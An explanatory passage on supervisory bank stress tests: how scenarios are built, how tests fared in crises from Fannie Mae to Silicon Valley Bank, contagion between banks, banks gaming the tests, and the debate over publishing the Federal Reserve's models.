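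People are poor at making that decision from a story alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed why in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also suspend relations.

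The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. But an invasion followed by a suspension of diplomatic relations cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The story feels more likely because the invasion gives a reason for the suspension, but adding an event to a story cannot make it more likely.

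Stress scenarios invite the same mistake. Supervisors add causes and consequences to make a scenario coherent, which also makes it persuasive. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five happening is only 17%.

The fallacy may also lead a group that concentrates on one vivid crisis to overestimate the chance of that crisis and underestimate the chance of a crisis of some kind, because it has not pictured the others. Writing several different scenarios helps. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the error much less often when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description, so a supervisor might do better to ask in how many of the next 100 years a scenario would occur.

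Vivid detail can also be useful. Before 2008, bank boards dismissed severe scenarios as implausible, and a convincing story might have made them pay attention. A supervisor can reasonably use a detailed story to work out losses, as long as nobody treats its persuasiveness as evidence of how likely it is.

### Does a test of resilience need a probability?

One reply to all these difficulties is that a stress test does not need a probability. The Federal Reserve (2026) emphasises that its scenarios are not forecasts. If a bank would still have enough capital after unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by 30%, that is true whether such a recession comes once in 20 years or once in 200.

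This is right, but supervisors must still decide how severe the test should be. A harsher test means more capital, which may have economic costs. The Federal Reserve cites evidence that stress tests may have reduced credit to small and young businesses in some counties, but also research suggesting that businesses largely found the money elsewhere. A supervisor that tests 10% unemployment and not 14% has in effect decided that the worse recession is too unlikely to justify the extra capital. The American rules base that judgement on the historical record. Five severe recessions in 50 years is one a decade, but a recession that also brings such large falls in the prices of houses, commercial property and shares must be rarer, and the rules do not specify how much rarer.

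Rough probabilities are often enough for this purpose. A supervisor deciding whether to guard against a crisis needs to know whether its probability is closer to one in 30 or one in 3,000, but can usually ignore the difference between one in 30 and one in 40. Even a rough estimate may be impossible when nobody knows the correlation. In the two-variable example, changing ρ from 0.5 to −0.5 cut the probability by a factor of more than 200.

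Passing one scenario also does not prove that a bank would survive another. The Federal Reserve accepts that no single scenario can cover every possibility, so it makes the scenario severe enough that banks that pass it could also withstand other plausible events with similar losses. This works well when those events hurt the same assets as the scenario, but less well otherwise.

In the earlier example, the bank with loans and bonds lost £22 million if interest rates fell and £38 million if they rose. To make the falling-rate scenario as demanding as the rising-rate one, supervisors would have to assume that unemployment rises by 8.2 points instead of 5. For a bank with twice as many bonds, they would have to assume a rise of 11.4 points.

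## How have the tests fared against real crises?

A stress test can produce the wrong result because the scenario is too mild, the models misjudge the losses, or the banks' data are wrong. It can also test for the wrong problem, as when a bank with enough capital runs out of cash. All of these failures have happened since 2002, often more than one at a time.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002–2008

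Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages or guarantee them against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law gave them their own supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. From 2002, each company had to hold enough capital to get through ten years of stress, plus 30% for other risks.

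The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac covered two scenarios, one in which long-term interest rates rose sharply and one in which they fell. In both, house prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbours from 1984 to 1993. Both companies reported more capital than the rule based on the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. The government took control of them in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

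Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) investigated what had gone wrong in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. They rebuilt OFHEO's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, and fed it the actual house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model, not the scenario. The model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but the actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

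OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose original loan was more than 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was less than 60%. By the end of 2008, that ratio was 16 in newer data. The model also left out credit scores and whether the lender had documented the borrower's income.

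Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. Frame and colleagues then worked out when a better test would have shown that the companies needed more capital for these mortgages.

| Version of the test | First sign of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and scenario | None by mid-2008 |
| Updated model with credit scores and other added data | About a year before the rescue |
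| The same model with the actual fall in house prices | End of 2006 |

The last row relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2006 how far prices would fall. The middle row relies on it less, because OFHEO could have updated its estimates with data available at the time.

The scenario was also too mild. Its house prices fell 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in the real slump. Frame and colleagues don't count that alone as a flaw, because the drawbacks of a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might outweigh the benefits. The assumption that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, just when new mortgages become more likely to default, is harder to defend.

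OFHEO also tested only the loans the companies already had, although loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. Today's static balance sheet would not have solved this problem, because it assumes that lending standards stay the same.

One likely reason for the neglect is that the law required OFHEO to publish the whole model, including its parameters, which slowed every change. Barr cites this case in warning against putting the Federal Reserve's models out for public comment, which he fears would make them just as hard to update.

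### The Irish banks, 2010

The European test of July 2010 had a pass mark of 6% for tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1. Allied Irish Banks (AIB) finished the adverse scenario with 6.5% and Bank of Ireland with 7.1%, according to interest.co.nz's *Seven ninety one EU banks fail stress tests*. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that AIB passed on the assumption that it would raise the €7.4 billion the Irish regulator had already demanded.

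By late November both banks were waiting for another bailout. Ireland had to ask its European partners and the International Monetary Fund for help, and received an €85 billion programme. The Yale Program on Financial Stability (2021) interviewed Patrick Honohan, who was governor of Ireland's central bank during the episode, about what happened.

In March 2011 the Irish central bank completed a much tougher test of its own and found that four lenders needed another €24 billion. AIB needed €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *Irish banks fail another stress test*. The total included an extra cushion of about €5 billion, so the €24 billion overstates the error in the 2010 test. Even without the cushion, the Irish shortfall was far larger than the €3.5 billion the European authorities had found across all 91 banks in 2010.

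The loss estimates for property loans were probably too low, even though Irish officials had tried to correct for this. In the 2010 exercise, they used higher loss rates on these loans than the European method prescribed, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*.

The test also left out the link between the banks and their government. Ireland had guaranteed the banks' debts, so losses at the banks became losses for the state. *Address by Governor Patrick Honohan* describes how depositors and bondholders took their money out and central bank lending replaced it. By November 2010 the government's own borrowing costs had risen so far that it was unclear whether it could sustain its debts.

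The 2010 scenario included a fall in the value of government bonds, but not a government becoming unable to support its banks. The results depended partly on continued state support for 38 of the banks tested, according to Retail Banker International's report at the time, *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*.

### Dexia, 2011

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, easily passed the EBA's first test in July 2011. Its core tier 1 ratio, another forerunner of CET1, was 10.4% at the end of the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Three months later Belgium bought the bank's Belgian arm for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

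Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing in the summer of 2011. It also had contracts that protected it against rising interest rates. When rates fell, it had to hand over cash as security on them, just as cash was getting scarce.

The 2011 scenario assumed that EU output would be four percentage points below the baseline forecast, with losses on government bonds that banks held for trading and higher provisions elsewhere, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). The test made borrowing more expensive for banks but did not model lenders refusing to lend at all. Assuming a harsher recession would have lowered Dexia's capital ratio without revealing the main danger, which was that lenders would stop funding it.

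The ratio also made Dexia look stronger than it was. Dexia had total assets of more than €550 billion at the end of 2010, but the rules gave low risk weights to loans to governments and counted the total as only about €140 billion. Its capital of about €17 billion was 12% of the risk-weighted figure and about 3% of total assets.

### Banco Popular, 2016–2017

The EBA's 2016 test covered 51 banks and had no pass mark, but investors generally looked for a capital ratio of at least 5.5%, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests*. The Spanish bank Banco Popular ended the adverse scenario with a CET1 ratio of about 7%. In June 2017 depositors withdrew so much money that the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The EU's resolution authority wiped out its shareholders and sold it to Santander for one euro.

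Spain's economy was growing by about 3% a year in those months, so Popular failed in conditions far better than those it had apparently survived in the stress test.

One of Popular's main problems was the value it put on its property loans and repossessed buildings. It lost about €3.5 billion in 2016, mostly because it wrote those assets down. In April 2017 it announced that an internal audit had found errors in its accounts. A hurried valuation for the resolution authority put the bank's worth at minus €2 billion in the central case and minus €8.2 billion in the worst case. When estimates of a bank's current worth can differ by €6 billion, an estimate of its capital after three bad years can't be reliable.

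The 2016 test had a mixed record with other banks. Italy's Monte dei Paschi came last, with a negative capital ratio, and the Italian state had to recapitalise it in 2017. AIB's ratio fell to 4.3%, well below Popular's, yet the Irish government sold part of AIB on the stock market in the month Popular failed.

### The pandemic, 2020

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario in which US unemployment peaked at 10%. In April the actual rate reached 14.7%. The loss equation for the imaginary bank used earlier predicts £35 million of mortgage losses from an 11-point rise in unemployment, compared with £2 million in an ordinary year. But real banks wrote off about 0.5% of their loans in 2020, much the same as in 2019.

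Congress had sent money to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for several months, and given small businesses loans that many did not have to repay. Borrowers with federally backed mortgages could postpone their payments. Many people who had lost their jobs could therefore keep paying their debts. House prices, which fell by 28% in the scenario, rose by about 10% over the year.

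A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose if several things all happened. In 2020 one of them happened, more severely than in the scenario, but others did not. The low losses therefore don't show that the loss models were too pessimistic, because the models describe recessions in which people who lose their jobs also lose most of their income. The banks' survival also doesn't show that the tests had made them safe, because losses never grew large enough to test their capital.

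The Federal Reserve ran extra calculations that June in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%, leaving out the stimulus payments and added unemployment benefits. In the worst version, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.0% to 7.7%, and several banks came close to their minimum. That may be a fair estimate of what would have happened without the support, but nobody can check it.

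The pandemic exposed a weakness in using unemployment to set a scenario's severity. Unemployment hurts lenders mainly by reducing borrowers' income, and government policy can prevent that. Anyone who fits a loss model to data that include 2020 has to decide how to treat a year of very high unemployment and low losses. Treating it as an ordinary year will lower the model's projected losses, even for a recession in which governments do much less.

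### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Most of the new deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits.

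On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. Together, these withdrawals would have equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed SVB on 10 March. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, it lost about $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

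The Federal Reserve (2023) published the review on 28 April, with a covering letter in which Barr blamed the bank's managers first but also his own supervisors and rules. SVB's history with stress tests was complicated:

- From 2014 to 2018 it ran an annual capital test of its own, as the law then required. Congress relaxed the law in 2018, and the requirement lapsed.
- The Federal Reserve would have tested it for the first time in 2024. Under the rules in force before 2018, that first test would have come in 2020.
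- From the third quarter of 2022 it had to run its own liquidity stress tests every quarter, to see whether it had enough cash for periods from one night to a year.

SVB had therefore never taken the test that sets the stress capital buffer. It probably would have passed. Rising interest rates hurt SVB, but in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, rates on Treasury securities fell and stayed very low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023).

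Even a scenario with rising rates might have shown little damage. SVB had used an option in the rules to leave unrealised gains and losses on its bonds out of its capital. The Federal Reserve calculates that counting the losses on bonds available for sale would have lowered SVB's CET1 ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still well above the required 7%. SVB had about $15 billion more in pre-tax unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Those losses exceeded its CET1 capital of $13.7 billion, but they didn't count against its capital unless it sold the bonds.

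Steven Kelly, a researcher at Yale, doubted that a stress test was the right tool for a bank whose problems lay in its business model, but thought the Federal Reserve had missed a chance to add interest-rate risk to its 2022 test (CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023)). Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Senate it was shocking that examiners had failed to appreciate how rising rates affected the bank's bonds, even though the bank was reporting the bonds' value to them (Kupiec 2023).

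The liquidity tests did detect the danger, as SVB failed them repeatedly from July 2022. Its managers took some steps to line up more funding, but too slowly, and they switched to milder assumptions that made the results look better. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

Stricter standard liquidity rules would have helped SVB only a little. Under the rules that applied before 2018, the bank would have been about $14 billion short of liquid assets in February 2023, which is a tenth of what customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* say that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

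Barr says the Federal Reserve has since run exploratory scenarios on stagflation (recession with high inflation) and on the failure of large counterparties outside the banking system.

### Comparing projected losses with real ones

A handful of failures can't show how accurate the tests are for the many banks that survive. In *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) looked for a broader measure. Comparing projected losses directly with actual ones would prove little, because the adverse scenario almost never happens, so they used a two-step method instead.

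They first used the EU's 2014 test to estimate how each bank's projected losses responded to the economy. Each bank had reported projected loss rates on household and company loans for every country where it had large exposures, covering three years in both the baseline and adverse scenarios. They combined each country's GDP growth, inflation and change in unemployment into a single number and estimated how strongly each bank's losses depended on it. They then used these estimates to calculate losses from the real economic figures for 2014 and 2015, and compared them with the provisions that banks actually made.

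The data allowed comparisons for up to 92 of the 123 banks tested, before exclusions. On average, the predictions were neither too high nor too low. They explained 43% of the variation in the gap between banks' losses and the baseline projections in 2014, and 21% in 2015. The economists found no bias in favour of large or state-owned banks. Projections were somewhat too lenient in countries whose banking systems were already weak, especially Italy and, to a lesser extent, Spain, where Banco Popular failed in 2017.

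The economists looked at 949 occasions when official economic figures differed from forecasts, and at the share prices of 45 listed banks. When the figures were worse than forecast, the share prices of banks with higher predicted losses tended to fall more. Investors might have learned from the stress tests which banks were more vulnerable, or they might have known already.

These results are encouraging, but they come from fairly calm years. Average growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than in the baseline scenario, so the backtest provides little evidence of how well the models work in a severe recession. Philippon and colleagues also excluded 32 banks that had received state aid and were restructuring, which removed some of the weakest. Actual losses were also more unevenly spread than predicted, so the equations missed the largest losses, which matter most to anyone worried about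 failures.

The same method gave much worse results for the 2011 test, which Dexia passed. The estimates did not explain how losses departed from the baseline, and the baseline was too optimistic. By 2014 the ECB was checking banks' figures more closely, and Europe had some shared funds for bank rescues, which made it safer to publish bad news. Both changes may have helped, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

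The improvement may not have lasted. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenario also made the model changes that reduced those losses most.

Kupiec (2020), in *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion for the United States. He found that the variables used in stress scenarios tracked the common movements in American banks' performance weakly at best. The two studies are compatible, because Philippon and colleagues could compare 28 economies doing better or worse in the same year, while a study of one country can draw on only one economic history.

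### Comparing the tests with market prices

Share prices offer another check, because investors form their own view of how a bank would do in a crisis. This check doesn't require knowing what loans the bank has made. Suppose a bank owes £90 billion and its shares are worth £12 billion. If past price movements suggest the shares would lose 60% of their value in a market crash, they would then be worth £4.8 billion. If the bank should have equity worth 8% of its total value, it would need £7.6 billion, so it would be £2.8 billion short.

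Acharya, Engle and Pierret, in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared American and European tests with a simple market-based method. The two approaches gave similar pictures of how much banks would lose, but supervisors concluded that banks needed much less capital than the market-based method implied. Acharya and colleagues attribute the difference to regulatory risk weights, which make a bank with large holdings of supposedly safe assets look well capitalised. Dexia's 12% ratio was misleading for the same reason.

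Market prices are an imperfect standard. They showed little sign of stress before 2007, and they partly reflect investors' hopes of a government rescue. But their errors have different causes from those of a supervisor's loss model, so if the two point to similar losses, that is some evidence that the estimate is right.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner studied what investors learned from the Federal Reserve's stress tests. According to a summary by Philippon and colleagues, tested banks' share prices moved unusually around many of the dates when results came out, and the results revealed more about riskier and more indebted banks. This shows that the results contained new information, but not that the information was accurate, since investors may also react to a wrong number if it affects how much a bank can pay in dividends.

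### Failures that never happen

The list of banks that passed and then failed is bound to make the tests look bad, because those failures are public, while any failures the tests prevented can't be observed. Suppose a supervisor tells ten banks out of 100 to raise capital, all ten do, and all 100 survive the next recession. Perhaps the ten would have failed without the extra capital, or perhaps none would have. Nobody can tell which, because nobody saw how the ten would have done without it.

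Government rescues hide evidence too. After 2009 and 2020 it is impossible to know how many American banks would have failed without public support.

Comparing losses, as Philippon and colleagues did, avoids much of this difficulty. Issuing new shares does not directly change whether a bank's existing borrowers repay, so its loan losses remain a fair check on the projections. The check is imperfect because better-capitalised banks may lend more in a recession and so save some borrowers from default, but it is still much better evidence than a count of failures.

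On that evidence, supervisors can estimate ordinary loan losses reasonably well when someone checks the banks' figures and keeps the models up to date. They have been much worse at spotting banks about to lose their funding. Dexia, Popular and SVB all failed when lenders or depositors withdrew their money, and the capital test either did not cover the bank or gave it a comfortable result. Doubts about capital usually start such runs, so more capital makes them less likely, but a capital ratio does not show how quickly depositors would withdraw.

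A bank that raises £5 billion in capital after a test based on a hypothetical property slump can also use it to absorb losses from a war or a pandemic. The tests could therefore have made banks safer even if every loss estimate was wrong, provided they led banks to hold more capital than they otherwise would have. The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not lead them to hold more. Freddie Mac's estimated requirement under the test stayed below 2% from 2003 to 2007, while the simple legal minimum, which involved no scenario, was between 3% and 4.5%.

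## Which linked failures does a common scenario miss or create?

A stress test that examines each bank separately leaves out the losses that banks would cause one another by selling assets or refusing to lend. Giving every bank the same test can also create new links, because they all have a reason to own assets that lose little in the test. Their ability to do this depends partly on how much they know about the test in advance, which American banks and regulators have been arguing about since at least 2024.

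### How one bank's sales become another's losses

Second-round effects are the further losses that follow when institutions react to their first ones. Suppose two banks each have £100 million of assets. Bank A has £80 million of loans, £20 million of bonds and £8 million of capital. Bank B has £60 million of loans, £40 million of the same bonds and £7 million of capital. Both must keep capital of at least 4.5% of their assets. (To keep the arithmetic short, all assets have the same risk weight.)

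In the scenario, A loses £4 million on its loans and B loses £2 million. Then:

1. A has £4 million of capital left against £96 million of assets, a ratio of 4.2%. It is about £0.3 million short.
2. A can't find new investors in a recession, so it sells all its bonds and repays some of its debt. The sale pushes the bond price down by 5%. A sells at an average discount of 2.5% and loses £0.5 million, but its ratio rises to 4.6% because it is now a smaller bank.
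3. B values its bonds at market prices, so the fall in the price costs it £2 million. Its ratio drops from 5.1% to 3.1%.
4. B now has to sell bonds too. It would need to sell about £29 million of them even if its own sales had no effect on the price, which they would.

Separate tests of the two banks would show losses of £6 million, and B would pass. By the end of step 3 the losses have reached £8.5 million, and a £0.3 million shortfall at A has caused £2.5 million of them. B never lent A anything, so nobody would find the link by looking at what the banks owe each other.

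On a static balance sheet, the calculation ends at step 1, because A never makes the sale that hurts B. Supervisors can write a fall in bond prices into the scenario, and if they copy it from a past crisis, it will include some of the effect of forced selling at that time. But they have to choose the size of the fall before they know how many banks will run short of capital, so it can't depend on the test's results.

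Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, points out that the Federal Reserve's stress test leaves out the contagion that would occur if several large banks were under stress at once. He argues that the Federal Reserve should make up for this with cautious assumptions elsewhere in its models.

That is a blunt remedy. If supervisors raised loan losses by 20% in the example, B would still pass with a ratio of 4.7%. They would have to double B's loan losses to match the damage from A's sale, and under the same rule, banks that own none of the bonds would also need extra capital. The ECB's estimate of 12% extra losses in the 2025 EU test is for all the banks combined, whereas B's losses doubled.

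A test of separate banks can prevent some second-round effects without measuring them, as long as it finds the banks that would be forced to sell first. If an earlier test had made A raise another £0.3 million of capital, A would not have needed to sell its bonds, and B would have been fine.

### Asking firms how they would react

To measure these effects, a supervisor has to know what firms would do after their first losses. It can build assumed reactions into a model or ask the firms. The Bank of England asked them in its first system-wide exploratory scenario and published the results in November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. Many had never been in a bank stress test, although they trade in the same markets as banks.

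The scenario was a sudden, severe shock to market prices. Each firm estimated its losses and cash needs, then reported which assets it would sell, whom it would ask for a loan, and which customers it would stop lending to. The Bank then checked whether these plans were compatible, since a firm can sell or borrow only if another party will buy or lend. In a second round, firms reconsidered their plans given how others were likely to behave.

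Suppose pension funds plan to borrow £5 billion from banks, while the banks plan to lend them only £3 billion. Each plan may be sensible, but together they leave the funds £2 billion short, so the funds will have to sell something. The Bank found this kind of mismatch in the repo market, where firms borrow cash against bonds. Some firms expected to borrow more in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend them. The sterling corporate bond market had too many sellers for the number of buyers, which would have pushed prices down further.

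The market for British government bonds held up better. In September 2022, funds that pension schemes use to match their investments to their future payments had to sell these bonds so quickly that the Bank had to buy them. By the time of the exercise, these funds held larger reserves against such a shock. This is good evidence that a reform made this chain of forced sales less likely, although the evidence relies on what firms said they would do.

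Those accounts are the method's weak point, because a treasurer who had weeks to fill in a questionnaire may behave differently when prices are falling by the hour. The exercise also left out some investors who matter to British markets. But no capital requirement depended on the answers, so firms had less reason to make themselves look strong than in an ordinary stress test.

The Bank is now running a second exercise, on private markets. These include private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to them. A bank can be exposed to one company in several ways, for example by lending to the company, to the fund that owns it and to another fund that has lent to it. If the company fails, the bank may discover that three loans it had counted separately default for the same reason.

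The scenario came out on 19 June 2026. *Bank of England tests private credit's resilience against severe recession* (Milliken, 2026) describes an unspecified geopolitical shock that disrupts the supply of technology hardware and causes a deep global recession. The British economy shrinks by 4%, inflation rises, and the Bank of England raises interest rates to 7%. Companies that borrowed heavily at variable rates would face higher interest payments as their sales fell. The Bank does not appear to have published any results by early October 2026.

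In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Federal Reserve Board member Lisa Cook also called for exploratory scenarios that focus on particular sources of stress and cover a wider range of conditions than the annual test. Her proposal concerns banks, so it would widen the set of scenarios but might not show how banks and other investors would react to one another.

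### Banks that become more alike

A test that sets capital requirements also affects what banks choose to own. If the Federal Reserve's models project large losses on commercial property lending and small losses on another type of lending, every tested bank has the same reason to shift toward the other type.

Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, looked for this effect in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019). Using detailed loan data, they found that the portfolios of the largest American banks had become more similar since the Dodd-Frank stress tests began. Banks that did badly in a test tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks that had done well.

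The second finding is stronger evidence of the test's effect. Large banks might have become more alike after the crisis for many reasons, including the new Basel rules and the slow recovery they all faced. Without the test, it is harder to explain why the weaker performers in particular moved towards the stronger ones, though they may also have been copying better-run competitors.

Bräuning and Fillat also found that individual banks had become better diversified across industries and regions. Because they had all diversified in much the same way, the banking system's combined portfolio had become more concentrated. An invented example shows how a change can make each bank safer but joint failure more likely.

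Suppose there are two types of investment, property and shipping. For every £100 million invested, each has an 80% chance of losing nothing this year, a 10% chance of losing £4 million and a 10% chance of losing £12 million. Their losses are independent. Two banks each invest £100 million and have £7 million of capital.

| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One bank chooses property, the other shipping | 10% | 1% |
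| Both banks put half in each | 3% | 3% |

A specialised bank fails if its one investment loses £12 million. A diversified bank has only half its money in that investment, so it can survive the loss unless the other half loses something as well. Diversifying therefore reduces each bank's risk of failure by more than two-thirds. But the banks now have identical portfolios, so they always fail together, and the chance of a joint failure triples.

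A supervisor who tested each bank alone would see only the first column and approve the change. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. The chance that at least one bank fails drops from 19% to 3%, a large benefit. However, a surviving bank can take over a failed bank's customers and keep lending, which is impossible if both fail.

A shared model creates another link between banks. Barr warns that banks could end up in a "model monoculture", putting less effort into judging risks themselves and concentrating on the Federal Reserve's models. Suppose the official model underestimates the loss on a certain type of loan by $2 per $100, and 32 banks each hold $10 billion of these loans. Each bank is then $0.2 billion short, for a total of $6.4 billion. If each bank used its own model, with independent errors of about the same size, the errors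 would partly cancel out and the typical error in the total would be about $1.1 billion. The shared shortfall would also tend to grow, because the loans look safer in the test than they are, which gives banks a reason to make more of them.

This comparison makes banks' own models look somewhat better than they are, because those models can also share errors, as they did when bankers fitted them to the calm decade before the crisis.

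### Preparing for the test

Banks can prepare for a stress test more easily if they can predict its result. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the losses the Federal Reserve projected in successive years. For banks in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, the projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Results were also highly correlated across scenarios within the 2014 test, so the second scenario added little information to the first. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested that more varied scenarios would be more informative.

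Some of this correlation is to be expected, since a bank's loans change slowly and a large credit card lender will have large card losses every year. It is also compatible with the banks' complaint that their results swing unpredictably, because a bank may know where it will rank and still be unsure how much capital it will need. For example, if three banks have projected losses of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion one year, and $15 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion the next, the correlation is perfect, but each bank's loss has risen by half.

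Some banks needed only a rough idea of the scenario to lower their projected losses. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, they bought "macro hedges", financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They cut some banks' projected capital losses by billions of dollars.

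This protection was largely an illusion. For example, a bank might pay $20 million for three-month contracts that pay $1 billion if share prices halve. In a test that assumes they do, the contracts reduce the bank's projected loss by almost $1 billion. In a real recession, share prices might fall by 20% in the first three months and halve only after a year, so the first contracts would expire without paying anything. Renewing them might then cost $150 million because investors would take the possibility of a crash seriously, and the price would keep rising as the recession deepened. Barr says keeping such hedges in place would have become prohibitively expensive.

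Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. Barr uses the episode to argue against telling banks more about the test, but it also shows the limits of secrecy, because the banks did this while the Federal Reserve still kept many details of its models secret. They only needed to know that the next scenario would probably be another deep recession with a stock market crash, which anyone could have guessed from the previous ones.

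European banks run their own projections, so they could also change their models. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that such changes favoured the banks with most to lose in the 2016 test. They estimated the losses banks would have reported if projected losses had responded to the economy as they did in 2014. After allowing for changes in how risky the loans were, they attributed the remaining difference between estimated and reported losses to changed models.

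The pattern is consistent with banks adjusting their models to get a better result, but some of it could also be a statistical effect. If an estimate by chance exaggerates how sensitive a bank was in 2014, it will predict too large a loss for 2016, and the bank will seem to have changed its model to reduce the loss even if it didn't. The EBA's move to central projections leaves banks less room to make such changes, but it also makes their results depend more on the same official assumptions, so an error in those assumptions would affect all of them.

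### Should banks see the models?

In their December 2024 lawsuit, the banks' trade associations argued that because the models and scenarios help set a binding requirement, the public should be able to comment on drafts of them, as it can with other regulations. The Federal Reserve already published a description of its methods every year, but left out many equations and other technical details.

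The banks also want results they can plan for. If the stress capital buffer of a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets rises from 2.7% to 3.7%, the bank needs another $10 billion of capital. If it can't work out why the buffer rose, it can't tell whether the same will happen again next year, so it may keep spare capital in case of a bad result. Banks see this as money they could have lent or paid to shareholders.

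Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, agrees with much of this. In September 2024 she criticised the large swings in test results, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman shares outline for improving bank stress tests* (2024). When the Federal Reserve proposed its reforms in October 2025, she acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted them but said they were needed anyway. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* lists her reasons as limited transparency, volatile results and the lack of an appeals process. She also thought public comments would make the models more reliable.

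She has a point about errors. Morgan Stanley's challenge to its 2025 result led the Federal Reserve to change its models for every bank, and a researcher with no stake in the outcome might find other mistakes if the equations were public. If the Federal Reserve can require a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital, it should be able to explain how it arrived at the figure.

Barr accepts that the public should know the basic method, but compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He fears that the models will become as hard to update as the fixed test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that supervisors will fall behind as banks develop new products.

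He also expects the comments to be one-sided, because a bank has every reason to object to a model that overestimates its losses and none to mention one that underestimates them. If supervisors respond to each objection on its merits, they may correct the overestimates and never hear about the underestimates. Requirements would then gradually fall, even if every correction were justified.

After the comment period on its 2026 scenarios, the Federal Reserve reduced the price shocks for certain commodities and some mortgage-backed securities, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The Federal Reserve said the two revisions made the market shock more plausible and more consistent across similar assets. Both revisions were in the direction Barr predicted, but two changes in one year don't establish a trend.

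Barr expects banks with the full models to find the assets whose risks the Federal Reserve underestimates and buy more of them. They could also arrange temporary hedges more precisely than they did in the 2010s. He notes that the Federal Reserve accepted in its October 2025 proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

A more predictable test could reduce banks' capital even if nobody games it, because a bank that is fairly sure of next year's requirement needs less spare capital above it. The banks count this as a benefit of reform, but Barr thinks the spare capital helps keep them safe. Senator Elizabeth Warren took his side, saying of the proposed averaging, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide", as Banking Dive reported.

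Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this trade-off formally in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their theory, a bank that knows the regulator's model will choose investments that pass the test, including some it knows to be bad. A bank that doesn't know the model may avoid a good investment for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce this caution by making the test easier to pass, but they show that some disclosure can still be the best policy, for example when a shortage of capital would do little damage.

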